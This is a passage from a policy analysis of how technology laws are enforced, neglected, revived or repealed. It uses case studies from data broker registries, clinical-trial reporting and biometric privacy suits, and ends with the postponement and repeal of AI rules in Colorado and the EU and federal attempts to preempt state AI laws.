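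On paper the state complied, since the department ran the survey and delivered its report, and the law would look like a success if judged by completed reports. Because the failure was present from the first inventory, the law's drafting explains it better than fading attention does. As in New York, the law let those with something to disclose decide whether the definition covered them, and an agency that answered "none" faced no penalty and little risk of being checked. More staff at the technology department would have helped only if they had questioned the answers.

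California's inventory was more useful than New York's missing audits in one respect. When a state agency reports having no high-risk systems, a journalist with a contract or a court record can challenge that claim, whereas an employer that posts nothing has made no claim to test.

### Data brokers in California

Data brokers are companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. California has required them to register since 2020. At first the attorney general ran the registry, and a broker that failed to register risked a penalty of $100 a day. The Delete Act of 2023 doubled the penalty and moved the registry to the California Privacy Protection Agency in January 2024.

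The new agency announced a search for unregistered brokers in October 2024. By January 2026 it had acted against at least ten companies, mostly with fines of tens of thousands of dollars each. The fines are small for a large firm, but the cases are easy to prove because the agency only has to show that a company sold such data and was not on the list. Enforcement against data brokers grew several years after the first law passed, although they had never been a leading public issue.

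Compliance is still patchy. In June 2025 the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two privacy groups, compared the data broker registries of the four states that had one. Of the companies registered in at least one state, 291 were missing from California's registry, 309 from Vermont's, 475 from Oregon's and 524 from Texas's. Some of these companies may have had no duty to register everywhere, because the states define data brokers differently. The comparison doesn't remove the problem of null compliance, but it reduces it, because a company that has registered as a data broker in Vermont will find it harder to claim in California that it isn't one.

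The Delete Act also funds the registry and its enforcement through an annual fee on brokers, which the agency raised from $400 to $6,600 for 2025. With roughly 500 registered brokers, the fee brings in about $3.3 million a year. By contrast, New York's department had to staff Local Law 144 from a budget that also paid for inspecting tobacco shops and recovering sick pay. California's agency collects more when it finds another unregistered broker, so it has a reason to keep looking even when the public has forgotten about the registry.

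## Histories of technology laws that were defunded, ignored or revived

Enforcement could take ten years or more to fade, but most audits of disclosure laws cover only two or three years. Older laws can be followed for longer. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress founded in 1972 to advise it on scientific and technical questions, is an extreme case because Congress stopped funding it in 1995 but left its founding statute in place.

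### An office without a budget

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 assessments and other papers. In its final year it had about 200 employees and a budget of roughly $22 million, according to the American Institute of Physics. After Republicans won both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections, committee chairmen announced that they would close the office by leaving it out of the next spending bill for the legislative branch. House and Senate negotiators agreed to close it on July 27, 1995, as Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. OTA's statute was still in the U.S. Code in 2002, and *Fact Sheet* (Graves and Schuman, 2019) noted that the office still existed in law.

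Fading attention is a poor explanation for the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The same package of cuts would have abolished the Department of Commerce and reduced spending on NASA and the National Science Foundation. AIP reported at the time that Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board who wanted to keep the office, described the mood in Congress as "scorch and burn". Since $22 million was a tiny part of the federal budget, closing OTA mainly let Congress show that it was willing to cut its own spending too. Defunding of this kind happens by public vote and leaves the statute unchanged, so people who followed the budget knew about it, but someone who read only the statute book would not.

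Because the statute creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was never repealed, Congress could revive the office with a single line in a spending bill. In 2019 the House voted $6.0 million for the following year, but the final act contained nothing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had been developing its own technology assessments since fiscal year 2002, so legislators could get some of this advice without reopening OTA. OTA had also regulated nobody and charged no fees, so when its main users in Congress turned against it, few others had much to lose from its closure.

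### Clinical trials and the unused fines

A 2007 federal law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of completion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can seek fines of up to $15,107 a day, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. That could come to about $5.5 million a year for a single trial.

When a sponsor misses the deadline, the FDA first sends a "pre-notice" asking it to correct the problem. If the sponsor does not, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to act before it risks a penalty. The daily fine is therefore little threat unless the FDA sends formal notices.

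The FDA sent no formal notices until April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. Between 2013 and April 2026, it issued 232 pre-notices but only eight formal notices, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. The enforcement table on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists no fine for any of the eight, but it lists a response letter for each of the six oldest notices, dated about three and a half to ten months after the notice. If those letters mean that the sponsors had corrected their violations, a formal notice may be enough in most cases, and the agency could improve compliance just by sending more.

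The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year, more than it has sent in total, and to fine sponsors that still refused to comply. The FDA (2024) replied in February 2024. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion.

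Compliance with the reporting law improved anyway. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and were probably covered by the law. Sponsors reported results within a year for 13 percent of them, and eventually for 38 percent. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that sponsors had reported 41 percent of 4,209 more recent trials on time and 64 percent by the time of the study. In 2026 the FDA found no results for 29.6 percent of the studies it considered highly likely to be covered, which suggests that sponsors had posted results for about 70 percent.

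The three counts used different methods and covered different trials, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A regulation that took effect in 2017 clarified the duties, and in 2018 Goldacre's group at Oxford began publishing a running list of overdue trials. But DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found no further improvement after July 2018. They also found that companies complied more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors. Companies may take more care because they need the FDA's approval to sell their products.

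Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) reports that on March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers about over 3,000 trials. The number of recipients was nearly ten times the number of pre-notices since 2013. But BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* explains that the messages asked for voluntary compliance, so they did not start the 30-day period. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the agency's earlier enforcement "sporadic" and thinks the reminders may signal a tougher approach. Marty Makary, the commissioner who promoted the reminders, had left by June. In July, the table still listed eight notices and no fines.

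The trial reporting law has been almost unenforced from the start, like New York City's law on hiring tools, though enforcement has increased slightly over time. A campaign group, a team of academics and a new commissioner each put pressure on sponsors or the agency at different times, and none of them needed the general public to be interested in trial reporting.

### Conflict minerals after 2017

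The clinical-trials law was never strongly enforced, so it is a poor test of what happens when enforcement weakens. The conflict minerals rule is a better one, because officials relaxed enforcement on a known date and GAO counts the companies that file.

The conflict minerals rule comes from the Dodd-Frank Act and covers tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold, which armed groups in eastern Congo sell to pay for fighting. Since 2014, listed companies that need these minerals for their products have had to report each year to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They must first make a reasonable inquiry into where the minerals came from. If the minerals may have come from Congo or a neighboring country, the company must investigate its supply chain more thoroughly (due diligence). A company may lawfully use minerals that paid for violence, as long as it reports what it found.

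In April 2017, after a court had struck down part of the rule, SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement against companies that made only the first inquiry. Companies still had to file, but the staff had publicly announced nonenforcement of the more expensive half of the rule.

The number of filings fell more slowly after the statement than before it, though it should have fallen faster if companies had taken the statement as a sign that the SEC no longer cared. The filing counts below come from *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* and FineScale Modeler's *GAO releases yearly report on conflict minerals regulation compliance*. The last column shows the share of companies that, after the first inquiry, reported a conclusion about where their minerals came from.

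| Year | Companies filing | Average change per year since the row above | Reported a conclusion about origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,321 | | About 30% |
| 2018 | 1,117 | −51 | 56% |
| 2022 | 1,005 | −28 | 51% |

The first interval includes filings from before and after the statement, so the table cannot isolate the statement's effect. The yearly figures show no sudden fall. Supply Chain Connect's *Conflict Minerals Reporting Remains Steady* gives 1,083 filings for 2019 and 1,057 for 2020. In 2023 the number rose for the first time since 2014, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024).

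Companies also continued the due diligence that the SEC had relaxed. In 2018, 94 percent of those required to perform it under the rule reported doing so. The quality of the first inquiry had been improving quickly, and GAO's *Insights from Company Disclosures and Agency Actions* found that 49 percent of companies had reached a conclusion about origin by 2015. The improvement stopped after 2018. The share fell five points between 2018 and 2022, but this may be sampling error, because GAO works from samples, and a sample of 100 companies has a margin of error of about ten points.

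SEC officials told GAO that mergers and changes in business practices might explain the long fall in filings, Mondaq reports. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* reports that some people in the industry thought companies were filing incomplete reports, or none at all, because they did not expect the SEC to act. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, because a company that files nothing may simply have stopped using the minerals. Weak enforcement could explain part of the fall even though filings did not drop suddenly in 2017.

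Most companies that had started filing evidently kept going. By 2017 they had already paid to set up surveys of their suppliers, the form was still due every year, and a later commission could have withdrawn the staff statement. Many also had customers who wanted the same information for their own reports. In 2024, however, GAO found that the rule had not reduced violence in Congo, although the SEC disputed some of GAO's methods. An annual filing can thus become routine enough to continue under weak enforcement, whether or not it achieves what the legislature wanted.

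### Two cities and two technology scares

Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance on recombinant DNA in 1977, and Berkeley, California, passed one on nanoparticles in 2006. Both are still law. A large industry deals with the Cambridge ordinance in its daily business, while the Berkeley ordinance has had little visible effect.

Recombinant DNA research combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for it, and some of the university's own biologists objected that the work was unsafe. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who often picked fights with Harvard, held crowded public hearings and warned of "a Frankenstein" crawling out of the laboratory. The city council temporarily stopped the research and asked a board of residents to study the danger. Cambridge Day reports that the board's seven members included a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk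 at a typewriter ribbon company, and that none had experience in biological research. They recommended allowing the research under the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines, with some extra restrictions. In 1977 the council made the recommendations law and created a committee to oversee the research.

Within three years the system had nearly collapsed. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, reports that the chair warned in spring 1979 that departures would leave the city without a properly constituted committee. A 1978 ordinance had already repealed the rules by accident. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) says that the city had left them out of its annual publication of the bylaws. Of all these histories, this episode most closely follows the expected sequence of alarm, a new law and then neglect.

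Biogen revived the ordinance in 1980, when it wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge and its letter of inquiry exposed the mistake. One of its investors had warned that the city's committee would restrict its work, but Biogen's American scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its managers thought that neighboring cities without rules might adopt unpredictable ones. A rival firm, the Genetics Institute, soon met this problem in Somerville, which had no ordinance. It gave up trying to open a laboratory there in 1981, when the city began to consider a complete ban, and moved to Cambridge the next year.

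Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but refused a full public permit review every year because it feared losing permission after spending millions of dollars on the site. The council settled on annual inspections and passed the new ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one. The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard would also have to pay part of the cost of reviews.

The current text of the ordinance, in the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), sets fines of only $300 a day, but its other provisions matter more. Recombinant DNA work requires a permit that must be renewed every year, and permit holders share the cost of the committee's staff and consultants. New amendments to the NIH guidelines apply automatically unless the city's health commissioner acts on them within 60 days, which limits policy drift. If the NIH abolishes its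 guidelines, the last version stays in force in Cambridge.

Public alarm about recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had gone by 1982, when Biogen asked to expand and no residents came to the hearings to object. But banks and landlords had begun asking Cambridge's committee for proof that a biotechnology firm had the city's approval, because they did not want a local dispute to stop a building they were paying for. Scheffler found that the industry association then urged other Massachusetts towns to adopt similar rules. *Local recombinant DNA ordinance* (Lipson and Chalfen, 2000) reports that more than 40 firms did recombinant DNA work in the city by 2000. In June 2026, 130 companies held permits.

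In December 2006, Berkeley's council unanimously passed an ordinance requiring facilities that make or use manufactured nanoparticles to tell the city what was known about the particles' toxicity and how workers handled them (Los Angeles Times, *Berkeley puts nanotechnology under hazardous materials law*, 2006). These particles are so small that they can behave differently from larger pieces of the same material, and scientists knew little about their effects on health. The ordinance did not require new research or approval.

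Lerer (2013), in *Big Things in Small Packages*, examined how Berkeley, California's nanoparticle reporting law worked. When it began, only four facilities in the city made nanoparticles, among them the drug company Bayer and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The city charged them $150 an hour to review their reports, but it never recovered the cost of setting up the system, which took about 400 hours, worth $60,000 at that rate. Staff checked that reports were complete but lacked the expertise to check their accuracy. The reports stayed in paper files, and the city had not compiled the data.

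The city could fine a violator up to $500 a day, but its records through 2010 show no enforcement case. This does not prove neglect, because all four facilities might have complied. From 2006 to 2009 the city received 13 requests for the records from academics, 8 from public agencies, 6 from journalists and 1 from a private citizen. Most of the attention seems to have come from people interested in the ordinance as an experiment.

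In 2024 Berkeley rewrote the whole chapter of its code that contains the nanoparticle rule. The staff report, City of Berkeley's *Amending the Berkeley Hazardous Materials and Waste Management Code* (2024), attributes the rewrite to a regular state audit that found outdated passages elsewhere in the chapter. The new text, City of Berkeley's *Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 15.12, Hazardous Materials and Waste Management* (2024), keeps the duty to report nanoparticles. The staff report describes routine inspections under the code but does not discuss how the nanoparticle duty has worked. Bayer had needed only about five hours to prepare its report, and the duty may have survived mainly because nobody had a reason to remove it.

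Both cities charged fees, so the fees alone do not explain the difference. Cambridge had far more firms to share the cost. Its firms also needed the committee, because without a permit they could not open a laboratory or easily borrow money to build one. A Berkeley firm got nothing in return for its report. Cambridge's inspectors could also check laboratories against detailed national guidelines, while Berkeley's staff had no comparable standard for nanoparticles. Some of Cambridge's success was luck, because biotechnology firms wanted to be near its universities whatever the city's rules were. The same rules might have driven firms away from a city without Harvard and MIT, leaving its committee with no laboratories to oversee.

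### Biometric privacy in three states

Three states passed laws on the biometric data that companies can use to identify people, such as fingerprints, faces and voices, but the laws differ on who may sue. Illinois's 2008 law let individuals sue, while Texas's 2009 law and Washington's 2017 law left enforcement to their attorneys general. Facebook offered the same face-recognition feature in Illinois and Texas, so comparing the two states comes unusually close to a natural experiment.

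The feature, Tag Suggestions, scanned users' photos and proposed names for the people in them. Facebook introduced it in 2011 and ended it in 2021, The Texas Tribune (2024) reports. Users in Illinois sued in 2015, and the company, now called Meta, agreed in 2020 to pay $650 million. Texas sued in 2022 and settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years. The Texas Attorney General's Office called these the first lawsuit and settlement under the 2009 law.

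| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law passed | 2008 | 2009 | 2017 |
| Who may sue | Individuals | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| First major case | 2015 | 2022 | None widely known |
| Lawsuits | Well over a thousand | A few | None widely known |
| Settlement with Meta | $650 million | $1.4 billion | None |

Meta paid about $50 per resident in Illinois and about $45 per resident in Texas, where the total was much larger because the state has more than twice as many residents. The settlements differed mainly in who got the money and when. Illinois users who filed claims received several hundred dollars each, while the Texas settlement went to the state and its lawyers.

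Private lawsuits also reached many more companies. Illinois set damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself, and suits multiplied. Many came from workers whose employers used fingerprint scanners as time clocks. Google agreed to pay $100 million over its photo service, and TikTok agreed to pay $92 million over its app. No attorney general's office would have had the staff for so many cases, and most would not have pursued a small employer over a time clock.

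Hardly anyone sued under the Illinois law in its first seven years, even though it included a private right of action. Lawyers had to notice the law, find a defendant worth suing and persuade courts to accept the claims. In 2014 someone could reasonably have called it a dead letter. Its later success led the legislature in 2024 to limit how much each person could recover.

Texas law allowed a stronger penalty, up to $25,000 per violation, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Platforms to Pay $1.4B to Settle Texas Lawsuit* (2024). But the state did not use the law for 13 years, including the entire decade that Tag Suggestions ran. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) cites this record as a reason to let consumers sue for themselves.

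By 2022, the Illinois settlement had shown that a case over the same feature could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, and the case had established much of how the feature worked. Attorney General Ken Paxton had also begun to hire private law firms that were paid only if they won. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that Paxton signed no such contracts until 2020, when several senior lawyers left after accusing him of corruption. Since 2015 his office has approved 13 of these contracts, while California's and New York's have awarded none.

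Two private firms handled the Meta case, and Texas paid them $143 million, about a tenth of the settlement. A lawyer billed $24,570 for one day of work that would have cost taxpayers $641 when she was on Paxton's staff. His office had more than 700 lawyers, and the divisions that would normally have handled such cases kept more than 80 employees throughout. A staff shortage therefore does not fully explain why the law went unused, though Paxton said his office could not match the resources of the largest companies.

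Private firms thus did part of the enforcement in the Texas revival, under a public official's control. The firms bore the risk of losing, so the state could bring an expensive case without appropriating more money. This arrangement favors cases against very rich defendants, because a firm working for a share of the proceeds has little reason to pursue a small company or a paperwork violation. Darren McCarty, one of the lawyers who accused Paxton, also argued that private firms care more about the payment than about changing a company's behavior. Besides payment, the Meta settlement requires the company to notify the state of activities that may fall under the biometric laws. But Google said its $1.375 billion settlement with Texas contained no new restrictions. That settlement also covered location tracking, and the outside firm billed $156.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Norton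 Rose Fulbright Bills Texas $156 Million in Google Win* (2026).

Public enforcement may increase. In 2024 Paxton set up a unit for privacy law, according to Faegre Drinker's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Zeroes In on Data Privacy* (2024). If later attorneys general keep the unit, it could take on cases that would not attract a private firm.

Washington's 2017 law excludes photographs and data generated from them, so a case over Tag Suggestions would have been hard to bring there. The state may lack a famous case as much because the law is narrow as because individuals can't sue under it. In 2023 the state passed a separate health privacy law that covers biometric data and lets individuals sue.

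Besides allowing private suits, Illinois has stricter consent rules than Texas and covers employers more clearly, and its highest court removed an obstacle that might have stopped most of the suits. With only three states to compare, nobody can separate the effects of these differences. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that private suits let people enforce the Illinois law without waiting for a particular official to take an interest, whereas enforcement in Texas depended on one office.

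### The laws nobody writes about

These histories are a biased sample of technology laws because scholars and journalists write about a law when something notable happens, such as a billion-dollar settlement or the arrival of a famous industry. They pay little attention to a law that an office quietly enforces for 30 years, or to one that officials forget in its second year.

The history of recombinant DNA laws has large gaps. According to Cambridge Day, eight cities besides Cambridge and two states passed laws on such research. Emeryville, next to Berkeley, adopted rules after the biotechnology firm Cetus had opened laboratories there, and Scheffler reports that Cetus stayed, hoping the city would not enforce them. The version of New York's law published by the State Senate still provides for the health commissioner to certify people who do this work, but there is no well-known history of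 how the state has used it. If most of these laws faded, Cambridge is an exception, and studying it alone would make local technology laws look much more durable than they are.

Which laws count as neglected also depends on when a study is done. A 2014 survey would have included both the Illinois and Texas biometric laws, but by 2021, of the two, only the Texas law would have been included. A fair estimate of how often laws fade would start from a full list of the technology laws passed in a given period, including obscure ones, and check each law after 5, 10 and 15 years. Until someone does this, the histories can suggest why laws fade or recover, but not how often.

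### What keeps a law in use and what revives one

The evidence is strongest for private lawsuits, because we can compare how Illinois and Texas dealt with the same company over the same feature. Private lawsuits work best when the law sets a fixed sum for each violation and many people can show that the company violated their rights. A missing safety report has no obvious individual victim, so allowing private lawsuits might produce few cases under a law that requires only disclosure.

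Earmarked fees can protect an office from budget cuts if enough firms pay them. Cambridge can divide the cost among 130 permit holders, but Berkeley started with four facilities. A law that applies to a handful of developers would need high fees to support even a small team, which might give those developers more reason to oppose it.

A permanent body makes particular people responsible for a law, but it does not guarantee that they will stay. Cambridge's committee lost its members within about two years and became durable only after firms needed its decisions to start work. OTA closed despite having 200 employees. Routine filing takes fewer resources than any of these, and the conflict minerals rule suggests that companies will keep producing a report they already know how to prepare even when the regulator relaxes part of the duty. But a full set of filings can hide that nobody reads them,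 as Berkeley's paper files did.

The laws that recovered had backers with much to gain from them and did not need a new wave of public alarm. Biogen wanted predictable rules, and the Texas law firms wanted a share of a settlement. Neither had to persuade a legislature to pass the law again, because disuse does not repeal an American statute. OTA's supporters valued its advice, but none of them stood to gain enough to force Congress to pay for it. The clinical-trials law falls between these cases. Its campaigners won more transparency, but they could not sue the sponsors themselves, and the agency kept control of the fines.

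A revived law can also come too late for its original purpose. Texas collected $1.4 billion for face data that Meta had gathered over ten years, but by then the company had ended its face-recognition feature. Money can partly make up for that kind of violation, but a warning about a dangerous product does little good if the regulator gets it ten years after the accident it could have prevented.

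## How often laws are openly repealed, postponed or overridden

Nobody has measured how often technology laws go unenforced, but political scientists have counted major repeals by Congress. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found 89 between 1877 and 2012, an average of about 1.3 per two-year Congress. The government publishes no list of repeals, so they searched old newspapers and reference books, as they explain in *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015).

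The risk of repeal for any one law depends on both this count and the number of major laws Congress could have repealed. If there were, hypothetically, 300 such laws at any time, each would have faced a risk of about 0.2 percent a year.

Ragusa estimated each law's risk of repeal in an earlier study of landmark laws that Congress passed between 1951 and 2006. The political science site Good Authority reports that the risk rose for about ten years after a law passed, peaked at about 13 percent per two-year Congress (roughly 7 percent a year) and fell to perhaps 3 percent (roughly 1.5 percent a year) after 40 years. These rates are high because Ragusa counted a law as repealed if it lost at least one provision, according to LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010).

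In that post, Ragusa applied the model to the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010. Ragusa guessed that the act had 1,300 provisions and estimated a 52 percent chance that the next Congress would repeal at least one of them if Republicans won only the House. They did, and in 2011 Congress repealed a provision that made businesses file extra tax forms about their suppliers, but the act itself survived.

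State policies can last even longer. In a sample of state referendums since 1900, just under 80 percent of the policies that voters narrowly approved were in place a century later. Just under 40 percent of those that voters narrowly rejected were also in place, because supporters often got them passed later. A steady loss of 20 percent over a century would be about 0.2 percent a year. Referendums may be a special case, since some states limit legislators' power to change what voters approved, but smaller samples of ordinary legislation show a similar pattern.

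The best explanation for this persistence is that people stop thinking about a policy after the vote, so few politicians bother to reopen it. Fading attention could therefore protect a law from repeal while also weakening its enforcement. The referendum figures cannot show weaker enforcement, because they record only whether a policy was legally in place, not whether officials applied it.

### Ending a program, repealing a law and amending one

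Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, studied how long federal domestic programs last and concluded that they are far from permanent. They found that Congress was more likely to cut or end a program when its partisan makeup differed from that of the Congress that created the program.

Their results don't measure the risk of repeal, because a program can end while its statute survives. Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, for example, but left its statute in place. A legislature can also repeal a statute and continue the same program under a new one.

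Amendment has its own causes. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, point out that later legislators strengthen some significant laws and weaken others, so a high rate of amendment does not necessarily mean that laws are losing force. But one amendment can weaken a law as much as a repeal. In 2017 Congress reduced the Affordable Care Act's penalty for not having insurance to $0 but left the requirement to have insurance in the text, so a count of repeals would not include the change.

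Formal changes can also escape public notice. The law professor Gabriel Scheffler (2024) found that Congress and the courts had removed or cut back several of the Affordable Care Act's most consequential provisions, some before they took effect and others with very little publicity. For example, Congress twice postponed a tax on expensive employer health plans, then repealed it in 2019 before anyone had paid it.

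### When repeals succeed

In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa describes a study with Birkhead of every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years. They found that repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than amendments, reauthorizations, spending bills or new laws. Legislators can adjust a new law and trade votes until enough of them support it, but with a repeal they mostly have to choose between the law and whatever came before it. The groups that benefit from the law and the party that passed it will also defend it.

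Repeals were most likely when a united party had just won Congress after a long time out of power. For Republicans in 1995, Ragusa and Birkhead estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in party unity roughly tripled the chance of a repeal. Unity made no difference for a majority that had controlled both chambers for a decade. One party's control of the whole federal government only weakly predicted repeals.

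If states work in the same way, the main danger to the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be Republicans winning power there after years in opposition. But Ragusa's explanation still allows for a good deal of partial rollback. Ragusa thought the Inflation Reduction Act, with its large subsidies for clean energy, had a good chance of surviving the Congress elected in 2024. The act was not repealed, but in July 2025 Congress ended several of its tax credits early.

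Hardly any repeals come from a major national campaign. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, identify only three such campaigns against domestic measures since 1900. They targeted Prohibition, a clause about labor unions in the Taft–Hartley Act, and the Affordable Care Act, and only the campaign against Prohibition succeeded. Party platforms called for several dozen other repeals, most of them now forgotten. Ragusa and Birkhead found 89 major repeals, so opponents evidently do not need a campaign on that scale to remove a law.

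### AI rules since January 2025

Governments have postponed or removed several prominent AI rules since January 2025. Other attempts, mostly by the federal government against state laws, have so far failed or remain unfinished.

| Date | Who acted | Action | Had the targeted rules taken effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | President Trump | Revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI | Yes |
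| July 1, 2025 | U.S. Senate | Removed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, so preemption failed | Some had |
| August 2025 | Colorado's legislature and governor | Postponed the state's AI Act from February to June 30, 2026 | No |
| December 11, 2025 | President Trump | Ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws | Some had |
| April 24, 2026 | Justice Department | Joined a lawsuit against Colorado's act | No |
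| May 14, 2026 | Colorado's legislature and governor | Repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower one that starts on January 1, 2027 | No |
| June 2026 | Two members of the U.S. House | Published a draft bill to bar state laws on developing AI models for three years | Some had |
| July 27, 2026 | European Union | Brought the Digital Omnibus into force, postponing high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 | No |
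| August 2026 | Justice Department | Supported a lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software | Yes |

Biden's order was the easiest to undo, because a president can revoke an earlier president's order with a signature. It told the government to collect safety test results from developers of the largest models. Trump regarded it as an obstacle to innovation and revoked it after nearly 15 months.

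Colorado's act would have required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI in important decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect. They failed to agree on changes in the regular session of 2025, and in a special session that year they agreed only to postpone the date it would take effect.

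They replaced the act about six weeks before that date, so it never took effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) notes. The final votes on the replacement were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, a lead sponsor of the replacement, had also sponsored the original.

A change in party control cannot explain this repeal, because Democrats controlled the state in both years. The case fits Hacker's prediction about easy formal change somewhat better, and it shows that a party will sometimes openly repeal its own law. Having a replacement to vote for probably helped, because legislators did not have to choose between the existing law and no law, which is the choice that makes repeals so hard to pass.

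The replacement keeps much of the disclosure. Developers must document their systems, and people must get a notice, an explanation of any decision against them and a chance to ask for human review. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from a privacy group, objects that legislators removed many important safety and testing requirements. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give companies 60 days to correct a fixable violation before suing. Colorado thus dropped the more demanding duties and kept those most like the ones in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. This is mildly reassuring for transparency laws, though less so for Illinois's audits.

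The EU also postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, through a Digital Omnibus that came into force six days before the first group would have applied on August 2, 2026. That group now applies from December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2, 2028. The delay does not affect the separate rules for general-purpose models. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the EU and Colorado changes to the same worry about overregulation, so they are probably not independent.

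Both changes came just under two years after the original laws, much earlier than the ten-year peak in Ragusa's study. Both removed or delayed duties before they started, when companies could still avoid the cost of a compliance system. SB 53's duties have already started. The RAISE Act's duties will start in January 2027, but the Illinois audits, probably the most expensive duty in the three state laws, do not begin until 2028.

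Any count of rollbacks depends partly on how one classifies borderline cases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to soften it, including by cutting the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. One could count this as an early rollback or as the last step in passing the law.

The estimated rate depends even more on the comparison group. States adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures, so a single repeal in Colorado suggests a very low rate. But the two best-known broad laws on high-risk AI were Colorado's and the EU's, and legislators repealed or postponed the main duties in both before companies had to comply. The frontier laws are narrower and cheaper to follow, so their risk is probably between these extremes.

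### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress has so far failed to preempt state AI laws. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, Republican leaders failed to attach similar language to the annual defense bill.

Trump then tried to act without Congress. According to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*, he issued an order on December 11, 2025, telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department memo creating the task force made such challenges its "sole responsibility". Trump also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. A president cannot override state laws by order alone, so the order could only start lawsuits and put pressure on the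 states.

The order named only one state AI law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block that law, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the state was forcing companies to build "woke DEI ideology" into their products. This argument applies much better to a law that requires companies to prevent discrimination than to one that requires them to report safety incidents.

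The lawsuit paused enforcement against xAI before any judge decided whether the law was constitutional. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the act against the company while it sought an injunction. Scace (2026) calls the pause a temporary restraining order in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Legislators replaced the act less than three weeks later, but they had been trying to change it since 2025, so the suit may only have hurried them. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still on hold in October while the attorney general prepared rules for the replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the case could delay the new law too.

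Minnesota's ban on software that generates fake nude images of real people has held up better. It took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI had sued five days earlier (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*), and the Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. Because the ruling was based largely on the delay, it is weak evidence of how a prompt challenge to another state's law would go.

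The administration has continued to ask Congress for a statute. AlgeriaTech reports that on March 20, 2026, the administration recommended preempting "unduly burdensome" state rules. The House draft in June, from one Republican and one Democrat, would affect the frontier laws most directly, because it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* explains that the draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. If the draft passed, SB 53 could lose its force while developers kept some of the same duties under federal law.

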